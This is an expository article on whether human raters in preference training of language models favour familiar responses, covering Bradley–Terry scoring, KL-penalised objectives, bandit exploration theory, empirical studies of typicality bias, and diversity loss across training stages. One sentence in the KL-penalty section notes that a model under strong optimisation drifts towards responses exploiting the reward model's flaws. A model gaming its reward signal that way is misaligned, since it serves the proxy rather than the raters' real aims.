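# Incentivised exploration by human raters in preference-based training of AI models

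## How preference training works and why exploration matters

In preference-based training, people compare an AI model's responses, and the developer trains the model to give more responses of the kind they preferred. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped make ChatGPT successful. A *rater* is anyone whose judgement of a response is used in the training, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user who picks the better of two answers.

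If raters prefer familiar kinds of responses and see no value in trying something new, training may never reveal that an unusual response was better. Economists and computer scientists call the general problem *incentivised exploration*. They study how one party, the *principal*, can get self-interested people to try options of uncertain value when the lessons mostly benefit others. They developed the theory with customers, patients and website users in mind, and no published experiment appears to have tested it on raters of AI output, where the principal would be the model's developer. Whether the theory applies to raters depends on how their choices affect the model and on what counts as exploration.

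### From a prompt to an updated model

A language model begins as a *base model*, which its developer trains on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model continues text more readily than it answers questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was asked to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush and then continued with text about internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties.

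Everything after this stage is called post-training. Lambert divides it into instruction tuning on example answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Preference training mostly affects style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. For these qualities, comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

Developers still rely on preference training. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes training a reasoning model to follow human preference signals alongside feedback on specific tasks. xAI (2026) trained Grok 4.20 partly by reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals". OpenAI is less specific about GPT-5.6, but says the model's training data includes material that users and human trainers provide or generate.

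OpenAI set the pattern for this procedure with InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. The company hired about 40 contractors and had them write good answers to a range of prompts. It then fine-tuned its base model, GPT-3, on those answers to produce a model that could follow instructions.

In the simplest version of the next stage, the model randomly samples two responses to the same prompt, so they usually differ, and a rater marks the better one. To speed up comparisons, OpenAI showed each contractor between four and nine responses and asked for a ranking. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI's reward-model dataset covered about 33,000 training prompts. More recently, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released an open dataset of over 40,000 human-annotated samples.

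OpenAI used the comparisons to train a *reward model*, a network that gives a response to a prompt a single score, which is higher for responses that raters would probably prefer. In the last stage, the language model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No rater took part in this stage. The reward model had to extrapolate when it scored any kind of response that the contractors had never compared.

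Most of the responses the contractors compared came from OpenAI's fine-tuned models, and some came from versions that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The team could repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the latest model's output. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which OpenAI considered quite high for such a complex task, though it still leaves a good deal of noise in the data.

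### From choices to scores

The usual bridge between raters' choices and numerical scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Each response has a score $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

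If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the rater picks A with probability 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

To fit a reward model, the developer uses this formula in reverse, searching for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. If raters picked A over B in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can therefore reveal differences between scores, but not their absolute level. The basic formula also assumes that all raters share the same underlying preferences, which real groups of raters do not.

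The formula also doesn't include raters' reasons. Suppose raters choose one response in a pair 73% of the time because it is more accurate, and one response in a second pair 73% of the time because it reads more smoothly. Both responses get the same lead in score over their alternatives.

### How expected a text is

Any talk of familiar and unusual responses needs a measure of how expected a text is, and a language model supplies one. At each point in a text the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying together the probabilities of the tokens that actually follow gives the probability of the whole text. These products quickly become tiny, so researchers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

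$$\log p(s)=\sum_{t}\log p(s_t \mid s_{<t})$$

Here $s_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $s_{<t}$ is everything before it. The result is the text's *log-likelihood*. If each token in a four-token text had probability 0.5 given the tokens before it, the text has probability 0.0625 and log-likelihood −2.8. If the last token had probability 0.01 instead, the log-likelihood would be −6.7. A log-likelihood closer to zero means the text was more expected. Longer texts get lower totals simply because they are longer, so the average per token is often a fairer comparison.

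Microsoft AI measures how good its base models are by their negative log-likelihood on text held out from training. A base model's log-likelihood reflects what was common in its training text. Only experiments on people can show whether human readers find the same texts familiar and like them better for that reason.

### Reward against distance

In the reinforcement-learning stage a developer could simply push the language model towards the highest scores. But the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the raters, and under strong pressure the language model drifts towards responses that exploit its flaws. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the model as it stood after fine-tuning on example answers:

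$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts $x$ and the responses $y$ that $\pi$ gives. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In this case, it is the log-likelihood of a response under $\pi$ minus its log-likelihood under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, averaged over the responses $\pi$ currently gives. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly $\pi$ is penalised for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

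Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model close to the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, preventing *mode collapse*, in which a model gives nearly the same high-reward answer again and again. The objective also has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best model gives a response with probability proportional to

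$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model gives a conventional response 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time. If the two responses score equally, those shares don't change. If the unusual response scores one point higher, its share rises to 23% when $\beta$ is 1, and to more than 99.9% when $\beta$ is 0.1. If it scores one point lower, its share falls to 4% when $\beta$ is 1, and to about one response in 200,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

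So when $\beta$ is small, the trained model almost always gives the response that scores modestly higher, whether or not that response is better. A large $\beta$ preserves whatever variety the reference model had, but it also keeps a good response rare if the reference model rarely gave it.

Rafailov and colleagues used the exact solution to remove the need for a separate reward model. Rearranged, the solution expresses the score gap between two responses as $\beta$ times the difference in how far training has raised each response's log-likelihood above the reference model's. Substituting this gap into the Bradley–Terry formula lets a developer train the language model directly on raters' choices. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), is simpler to run and still uses the same formula to model raters' choices.

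### Learning by trying

The theory of exploration starts from the *bandit problem*, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". Someone must choose repeatedly among several options, or *arms*, and can learn an arm's average reward only by trying it. Slivkins (2021), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, gives an example in which a whole population never learns. Two options have fixed but unknown rewards. People arrive one at a time, and each picks an option and tells everyone who comes later the reward they got.

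Suppose everyone expects a reward of 0.6 from option 1 and 0.5 from option 2, while the true rewards are 0.55 and 0.9. The first person takes option 1 and gets 0.55. That is less than expected but still more than the 0.5 people expect from option 2, so the second person also takes option 1, and so does everyone after. Nobody ever discovers that option 2 gives 0.9, even though each person chose sensibly given what they knew.

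Taking the option that looks best now is *exploitation*. *Exploration* is trying an option to learn about it although another looks better. The standard measure of failure is *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option:

$$R(T)=\mu^{*}\,T-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t)$$

In this formula, $T$ is the number of rounds, $\mu^{*}$ is the average reward of the best arm, and $\mu(a_t)$ is the average reward of the arm chosen in round $t$. In the example each person loses 0.35, so the regret after a thousand people is 350. If the second person had tried option 2, the regret would have stayed at 0.35. If option 2 had been worth only 0.2, that person would have lost 0.35 by trying it, and nobody else would have lost anything. Whoever explores bears the loss, while most of the benefit goes to those who come later.

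Random rewards make the trap easier to fall into, because early luck can lead a chooser to abandon a good option or stick with a bad one. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) simulated a "greedy" chooser, who always takes the option with the best estimate so far, on three options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If this chooser starts with the worst option and succeeds twice, its estimate for that option rises above the 50% it assumes for the untried ones. With further trials the estimate settles near 70%, which is still well above 50%, so the chooser keeps picking the worst option. Over ten thousand simulated runs of a thousand rounds each, the greedy chooser's average loss per round did not fall to zero.

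Two standard rules avoid this:

- **Upper confidence bound.** Add to each option's average reward so far a margin for uncertainty, $\sqrt{2\log T/n}$ after $n$ trials of that option, and choose the option with the highest total. An option can come out on top because it has paid well or because hardly anyone has tried it.
- **Thompson sampling.** For each option, draw at random one value for its average reward from the range that the evidence so far leaves plausible, and choose the option with the highest draw. Each option then gets tried exactly as often as it has a chance of being the best.

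Russo and colleagues illustrate Thompson sampling with three options. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, the second in 400 of 1,000, and the third in 2 of 5. A greedy algorithm keeps choosing the first. Thompson sampling has an 18% chance of trying the third, because so little is known about it, and almost never tries the second, which is very likely worse than the first.

Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, proves that the worst-case regret of any method grows at least roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, and that the upper-confidence-bound rule comes close to that limit. With a hundred times as many rounds, square-root growth multiplies regret by ten, while the regret of a chooser stuck on an inferior option grows a hundredfold.

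### Who does the exploring

Preference training closely fits these terms. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes its reinforcement-learning stage as a "bandit environment" in which the model receives a prompt, responds and gets a reward. The raters' work resembles what Slivkins calls *dueling bandits*, where the learner chooses two arms and finds out only which did better, without seeing a numerical reward. But a dueling-bandit learner uses earlier results to pick each new pair, while Rafailov and colleagues note that training on human preferences typically uses a fixed batch of comparisons collected beforehand.

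Both bandit rules also assume a single chooser who bears the downside of each trial and gets the benefit later. In preference training, a developer chooses the prompts, the model's probabilities determine which responses appear, and a rater with no stake in the eventual model judges between them. That rater may well be a *myopic agent*, who picks what looks best now and ignores what the choice would teach others. The rater may also have a *familiarity bias*, a tendency to prefer the more typical of two equally good responses. Who, then, decides what gets tried, and what happens if raters do not favour unfamiliar responses?

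## Testing whether raters favour familiar responses

A developer can check for familiarity bias in two ways. A *likelihood test* takes pairs of responses that raters judged equally correct and checks whether the raters preferred the one with the higher likelihood under a base model. An *originality test* has people rate originality and preference separately and checks whether the two ratings are correlated. In most of the likelihood tests researchers have run, raters chose the more predictable response somewhat more often than chance. In the originality tests they have run, original writing did about as well as other writing, or slightly better. Neither kind of test has yet separated a preference for familiar text from a preference for clearer or better-written text.

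### Why people might prefer the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed that raters systematically favour conventional text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They drew the idea from several lines of psychology research. People tend to like something more after encountering it repeatedly (the mere-exposure effect) and to judge material truer and better when it is easy to take in (processing fluency). They also cite the availability heuristic, by which people treat whatever comes easily to mind as more likely, and schema congruity theory, which predicts that people are less critical of information that fits what they already think.

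Zhang and colleagues cite this research as a reason to expect the bias, but they did not test which mechanism causes it in raters. The mechanisms can favour different responses. Mere exposure depends on what a particular rater has read before, so two raters could differ completely about which response is familiar. Fluency depends more on the writing, so a strange idea in short, plain sentences may be easier to take in than a commonplace one in tangled prose. If fluency is what matters, a developer could get raters to judge unusual ideas fairly by having the model express them plainly. That would not help much if raters dislike the ideas themselves for being new.

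### Pairs that raters judged equally correct

To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues split the reward that raters' choices imply into a part for real usefulness and a part for typicality:

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\,\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true usefulness of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a base model whose log-likelihood is a proxy for how typical the text is. The weight $\alpha$ is the size of the bias towards typical text. The noise term $\epsilon$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a rater compares two responses to the same prompt.

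If the two responses are also equally useful, $r_{\text{true}}$ cancels too. Putting what remains into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\ell_A-\ell_B)}}$$

where $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the log-likelihoods of the two responses. So the researcher needs pairs of equally useful responses, and then looks for the value of $\alpha$ that best predicts which one people preferred.

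Zhang and colleagues found such pairs, at least approximately, in HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They treated correctness as true usefulness and helpfulness as the reward. From the training data, they took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. They calculated each response's average log-likelihood per token under a base model and used it in a regression to predict which response had the higher helpfulness score. They did this with two base models, and again with all 28,283 available pairs, adjusting for differences in correctness.

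| Pairs | Base model | $\alpha$ (standard error) | Odds ratio per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,874 with equal correctness | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 (0.07) | 1.42 |
| 6,874 with equal correctness | GLM 4.5 | 0.65 (0.07) | 1.47 |
| 28,283, adjusted for correctness | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 (0.05) | 1.80 |
| 28,283, adjusted for correctness | GLM 4.5 | 0.49 (0.05) | 1.83 |

All four estimates are positive, and chance does not plausibly explain them. An odds ratio of 1.42 means a response's odds of being rated more helpful rise by 42% when its lead in likelihood grows by one standard deviation. From an even chance, that probability rises to 59%. The paper also gives a figure of 17 to 19 percentage points, which is the difference in probability between being one standard deviation behind and one ahead.

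The larger set of pairs has a smaller $\alpha$ but a bigger odds ratio. The figures imply that likelihoods in that set are about twice as spread out, so one standard deviation there is a much bigger difference in likelihood.

The equation uses the log-likelihood of the whole response, but Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average per token. If two responses are each 200 tokens long and one leads by 0.5 per token, its lead in total log-likelihood is 100. Multiplying that by their estimate of 0.57 gives a reward gap of 57, and the formula would then predict that raters choose the likelier response almost every time, which they don't. For responses of this length, the equivalent weight on the total is 0.57 divided by 200, or about 0.003. Any formula that uses totals needs this converted weight, including the same paper's formula for how much the bias narrows a trained model's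 output.

Used with per-token averages, the estimate gives a modest effect. A gap of 0.5 means that the tokens of one response were, on average, about 1.65 times as probable as those of the other. The reward gap is 0.57 × 0.5 = 0.285, and

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.285}}\approx 0.57$$

So raters would prefer the more typical response about 57% of the time. Given the uncertainty in $\alpha$, the figure could be between about 55% and 59%. To be preferred half the time, the less typical response would have to be better by 0.285 on the reward scale, which is enough to win 57% of comparisons against an equally typical response.

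A gap of 0.5 is fairly ordinary, since the standard deviation in HelpSteer's equal-correctness pairs is about 0.6. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) compared very short stories by language models at different stages of training, and the average pair differed by 0.30 to 0.45 per token. If the HelpSteer estimate applied to those stories, people would choose the more predictable one 54% to 56% of the time. That preference would be hard to notice in any one rater's work, but a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons could still learn it.

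### The same pattern in other datasets

Most preference datasets have no separate ratings for correctness, so Zhang and colleagues used a cruder measure for four of them. They took 2,500 pairs from each dataset, measured the likelihood of each response with five smaller base models, and counted how often the preferred response was also the likelier one. If raters have no bias towards familiar responses, and likelihood has no other link to quality, the preferred response should be the likelier one 50% of the time.

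The results ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%. The paper describes them as 4 to 12 points above chance, though a few are lower. The lowest two, 51.6% and 52.4%, come from OpenAI's TL;DR dataset, in which people compared summaries. With 2,500 pairs the margin of error is about two points, so 51.6% is compatible with no bias. The largest base model gave 56.4% on the same summaries. Human ratings in the second version of HelpSteer gave between 56.2% and 60.8%.

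The two remaining datasets provide little evidence about people, because GPT-4 supplied the labels for UltraFeedback and Skywork Preference is a mixture. Model judges may favour likely text for different reasons than people do. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that model judges were more likely to support a response if they gave it a high likelihood. Accounting for this removed 61% of the judges' apparent favouritism towards models from their own family, although the paper leaves open whether likelihood was the cause. Nik Khah and Bahreini found less consistent results when small models judged fiction. One family of models slightly favoured the more predictable story and the other slightly favoured the less predictable one, but most of these preferences were too small to distinguish from zero.

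The human evidence from likelihood tests consists of the two HelpSteer datasets, where the effect is clear, and the summaries, where it is weaker. Only the original HelpSteer analysis takes correctness into account.

### Rating originality separately

The likelihood a model assigns to a response is only an indirect guide to how unusual people find it. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked people directly. They had three versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the base model and two with different kinds of post-training, write four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, they took five poems from each model and held three contests among the 15 poems, for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. Online workers made 60 pairwise comparisons in each contest, for a total of 720. They judged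 each quality in a separate task so that being asked about originality would not influence their stated preferences.

The base model won all four contests for originality, none for pleasantness and one for preference. One of its poems about coffee begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while a post-trained model's begins "Rich aroma fills the air". West and Potts found that preference rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness rankings and −0.08 with originality rankings.

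The second figure is too close to zero to show that people dislike originality, though it is sometimes read that way. Two unrelated rankings of 15 poems would typically have a correlation about 0.27 above or below zero by chance, and the average of four such correlations would typically be off by about 0.13. Each poem also appeared in only about eight comparisons per contest, so the rankings are rough. The experiment shows that raters recognised originality and gave it little or no credit, but it is weak evidence that they penalised it.

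The base model's poems had the lowest median preference rank, between tenth and eleventh out of 15. If originality itself did not put people off, some other feature of these poems may have. They may be less polished, because a base model has not been trained to write what people ask for.

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, found a weakly positive relationship between novelty and preference. They used GPT-5 to identify novel expressions in pairs of passages, counted them relative to length, and tested whether the difference predicted which passage people had preferred. Three expert writers made 450 of the comparisons, and members of the public made another 450 on a website for comparing models. The experts tended to prefer the passage with more novel expressions for its length (odds ratio 1.88). The odds ratio for the public was 1.24, just short of conventional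 statistical significance (p = 0.054). The public was also less likely to prefer passages with more expressions that did not fit their context.

The experts may have been responding partly to signs that a person wrote a passage, rather than to its novelty. Each of their pairs set a trained writer's imitation of a famous author against a language model's, and in the main part of the study human writing contained more creative expressions than the models' writing. The public compared passages from two models, so their result is more relevant here, and the effect was small.

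These findings do not necessarily conflict with the HelpSteer estimate. Average likelihood depends on every word in a response, while Saakyan and colleagues counted particular phrases that seemed surprising. A passage could have a few striking images and otherwise be very predictable. Readers may like that combination, in which case an average over all the tokens would be a poor measure of their attitude to novelty. The kind of writing also matters, because HelpSteer responses are rated for helpfulness and few people want novelty in practical instructions, such as how to reset a password.

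Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CreativeInstruct*, reported what looks like a much stronger preference for the unusual. They trained a model to write more like its base version at certain points in a story, and compared it with the ordinary post-trained model on 50 prompts. Three students saw five stories from each system side by side. The students judged the new system more creative in 70.3% of comparisons and more diverse in 57.4%, though the second result was not statistically significant.

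But the students were answering a question about creativity. Someone can think one story is more creative and still prefer the other, as the raters of poems apparently did. Sahu and colleagues also asked about quality, but the students agreed with one another less than they would have by chance, and the researchers dropped the question. The students also saw five stories from each model, which made it easy to notice if one model kept using the same opening. A rater in ordinary preference training sees only two responses to a prompt and can't tell that one of them is what the model nearly always writes.

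### Novelty in grant review

Grant reviewing is closer to exploration, since reviewers decide which uncertain projects deserve a try. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real funding competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 150 short proposals to 142 researchers, about 15 each, and collected 2,130 scores on a scale of 1 to 10. They measured novelty with the keywords librarians use to index medical research, rating a proposal as more novel the more pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in a published article.

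After adjusting for the applicants' publication records and the topics and features of the proposals, the team estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel. Scores rose with novelty at first, but the penalty came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals. A straight-line estimate like $\alpha$ cannot show a pattern in which people like some novelty but dislike a lot of it.

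The size of the penalty is uncertain. Without adjustments, it was only 0.25 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjustments remove hidden differences between proposals, and they show that adding further adjustments hardly changes the result. However, they had the necessary information for only 689 of the scores. At about 14 reviewers per proposal, those scores cover roughly 50 proposals, which is few for a model with separate terms for individual keywords. The team also says it cannot rule out that very novel proposals really were less promising.

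Another finding from the same experiment is more reliable because it relies on the random assignment. Familiarity with a subject made reviewers harsher, and those whose expertise was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose expertise was most distant. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that experts notice more of a proposal's faults. If the same is true of raters, a programmer might judge a conventional piece of code more harshly than an answer about medieval history, contrary to the assumption that people favour what they know.

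### Other explanations for the likelihood effect

The HelpSteer analysis remains the most direct evidence that raters of AI responses have a familiarity bias, and it depends on the assumption that two responses with the same correctness score are equally good. They may not be. One could be better organised, or could answer the question that the user actually had in mind. Suppose that among equally correct responses, a response that is likelier by 1 per token is also truly better by an amount $q$ on the reward scale. The formula for the odds becomes

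$$\log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)}=(\alpha+q)(\bar{\ell}_A-\bar{\ell}_B)$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log-likelihood per token. The regression can only estimate the sum $\alpha+q$. If $q$ is 0.3, then 0.27 of the 0.57 is bias, and at a gap of 0.5 the bias alone would produce a preference of 53% instead of 57%. If $q$ is 0.57, there is no bias at all.

There is some reason to think $q$ is positive. In their main study, Saakyan and colleagues had 26 professional writers go through passages phrase by phrase, and measured how rare each phrase was in a very large body of text. In human fiction, rare phrases fitted their context as well as common ones did. In passages by two open models, the odds that a phrase fitted fell with each standard deviation increase in rarity, by about 16% for the older model and 38% for the newer one. When a language model writes something improbable, it has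 often made a mistake, so a rater who prefers the likelier response may be right.

The estimate of 0.57 for $\alpha$ could also be too low. The correctness scores came from human raters, and people tend to find fluent text more truthful. If raters overrated the correctness of familiar responses, the more familiar response in a pair with equal scores would be the less correct one, and matching on those scores would hide part of the bias. An objective check of correctness would settle this, at least for questions with definite answers.

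Even a perfect measure of $q$ would not settle what counts as quality. A response that is easy to read saves effort, which is a large part of what makes it good for someone who wants instructions. On this view, preferring fluent text is often sensible. The case for calling this preference a bias is strongest when fluency leaves the reader no better off, for instance when two explanations leave people equally able to do the task but they still rate the smoother one higher. Testing for this requires measuring what people can do after reading, which none of these studies does.

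Likelihood is also a rather poor measure of what people find original. In the study by Saakyan and colleagues, the writers did not find about 91% of the phrases in the rarest quarter creative, usually because the phrases did not seem novel to a human reader or did not work. About a quarter of the phrases the writers found creative were more common than average. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which uses ordinary words to good effect.

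A base model's predictions also don't show what a particular rater is used to. Someone who compares chatbot answers for a living has read many of them, and may find their style more familiar than that of the books and web pages the base model was trained on. These two kinds of familiarity can diverge. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how predictable stories were to an unrelated base model and to the fully trained version of the model that wrote them. In one model family, preference training made the stories slightly less predictable to the unrelated model than they had been after the previous training stage, but more predictable to the family's own fully trained model.

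An apparent preference for typical text could partly be a preference for long answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found, in an analysis of human preference data, that people slightly prefer longer responses. Longer responses may well also have a higher likelihood per token, because the first few words of a text are the hardest to predict and a short text has few others to bring down the average surprise. Nik Khah and Bahreini had this problem when they scored stories without the prompt. One model had written a "story" consisting of the single word "Silence", which was scored as extraordinarily surprising. They fixed the problem by putting the prompt in front of each story and holding length constant in the analysis. Zhang and colleagues define likelihood given the prompt, which should help, but they report no control for length.

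### Labels without a settled preference

All of these tests also assume that a rater's choice reflects a preference the rater actually has. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is often untrue. They looked for cases where the same person had rated identical or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models, a fifth of such pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 36% did. One PRISM rater scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater scored two requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0.

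Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish several reasons why a rater may give identical material different scores. The rater may have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Or the rater may form an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out, and form a different one later. A rater may also misread the question. When the team classified 44 cases of clearly different scores for identical material, 25 looked like non-attitudes and 14 like opinions formed on the spot. The team had selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general. Ghafouri and colleagues also expect preferences to be more stable where one response is clearly better than the other.

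Choices between two responses can be unstable as well. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which people compared answers that made different use of stored information about the user. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. Random choices would have matched about 50% of the time. A rater who picks the side she favours 80% of the time would agree with herself in 68% of repeats.

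How raters choose when they have no clear preference affects the result of a test for familiarity bias. If they choose at random, the bias looks weaker than it is. For example, if one choice in five is random and raters pick the more likely response 57% of the time overall, they must pick it about 59% of the time in the other four-fifths. But raters may instead pick whichever response is easier to read. The bias would then be concentrated in the comparisons where they have no clear preference, and a developer could reduce it a good deal by letting them answer that they have no preference.

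*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dealt with inconsistency by testing models only on the judgements in which people had called one response "much better". That is reasonable for checking whether a model can predict clear preferences, but it would be a mistake in a test for familiarity bias. Excluding close calls would remove most of the effect, because a small bias matters most when two responses are close. For example, an advantage of 0.285 on the reward scale raises a 50% chance of being preferred to 57%, but raises a 95% chance only to 96%.

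### What a better test would need

No published study seems to combine all the necessary controls, though most of them exist separately. The biggest improvement would be to vary familiarity deliberately, whereas the studies above relied on differences they found. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) did this for other features of responses, comparing people's preferences in ordinary data with their preferences between pairs that differed in one deliberately altered feature. To test familiarity, an editor could write a conventional and an unusual version of the same response, with the same facts in the same order.

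Such edits would change only the wording. Exploration also involves unusual ideas and methods, and testing how raters respond to those would require pairs that differ in substance. Mathematics and programming suit this test because a researcher can check that a standard solution and an unorthodox one both work before asking raters which they prefer. Quality is harder to check in stories and advice, where the best available method is probably to have a separate group of experts judge it, with enough time to look past an unfamiliar style.

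With pairs of both kinds, a sound test would include at least the following:

- Separate groups of people should judge preference, originality, clarity and how familiar each response seems. West and Potts separated their questions in this way, and asking for familiarity directly means that the result doesn't rest on a base model's likelihood alone.
- The two responses should be about the same length, and half the raters should see them in the opposite order. Where the researchers do use likelihood, they should include the prompt in the calculation and try several base models.
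- Some pairs should have an obvious right answer. Nik Khah and Bahreini checked their model judges by pairing each story with a copy of itself in scrambled word order. When they asked which was "more creative", one judge chose the scrambled version 87% of the time, but every judge passed when the question was which was "better". A few pairs like this would show whether human raters have understood the question and are paying attention.
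- Raters should see some pairs again after a few days, including some with slightly different wording, and should be able to say that they have no preference.
- The analysis should allow for a curve, since grant reviewers apparently liked moderate novelty and disliked extremes. It should also report experts and ordinary users separately.

A researcher would need about 400 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 57% at the usual level of significance, and nearly 800 to detect one of 55%. In practice the study would need more, because several judgements by the same rater, or about the same prompt, are not independent. It would still be small next to the tens of thousands of comparisons in a typical training dataset.

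If raters still preferred the familiar version when both versions were equally clear and correct, the developer would have good grounds for correcting the labels or changing how it collects them. If the preference disappeared once clarity was equal, the same correction would push the model towards writing that people find harder to read.

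## Tracing lost variety to its cause

A model that keeps giving the same kind of answer may have learned to do so from raters who dislike the unfamiliar, but there are other possible causes. If a model always recommends the same three famous novels, perhaps it suggested no others while the developer was collecting comparisons, so raters had nothing else to choose. Perhaps it did suggest others and raters rejected them. Raters may also have liked the other novels, but the reward model, which had been trained on few examples of them, scored them too low. Or raters may have slightly preferred the three famous novels, and the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the language model towards high scores) turned a 55% preference into near certainty.

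These explanations imply different remedies. Paying raters to consider unusual answers has no effect if raters never see any, and little effect if the optimiser makes such answers rare anyway.

### When variety disappears

A simple measure of repetition is the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this *collision probability* is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, divide it by the same figure for the people or texts the model should resemble. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself too much, and below 1 that it varies too much. Long texts almost never match exactly, so a researcher can instead use average similarity or count one feature. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name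 Concentration in LLM Fiction*, counted characters' names in stories by 20 models. On average, two characters picked at random from a model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time.

Losing variety is not always harmful, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer different answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) separated this effect from the loss of variety among correct answers. They studied Olmo 3, a family of open models with a published checkpoint for every training stage, sampling 16 answers to each prompt and measuring how much the answers differed in meaning. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the drop in variety remained when they compared only correct answers. On one set of programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of the lost variety there was wrong code.

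The choice of measure also affects whether variety appears to rise or fall. On story prompts, the variety of wording in one version of Olmo rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on the team's scale, while the variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the model was writing much the same story in different words.

Karouzos and colleagues then compared three versions of Olmo that started from the same base model. The Think version was trained on about 2.3 million worked answers by two teacher models. Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint and was trained on a broader mix of sources. RL-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results or other automatic rewards. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

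| Version | Supervised fine-tuning (example answers) | Direct preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss came before the model was trained on any comparisons. Human raters don't obviously explain the later losses either, because Olmo's preference data consisted largely of pairs built from the outputs of different models, with some judged by a GPT model. Instruct's 23-point drop is therefore not direct evidence about people, although a model judge may have picked up human tastes.

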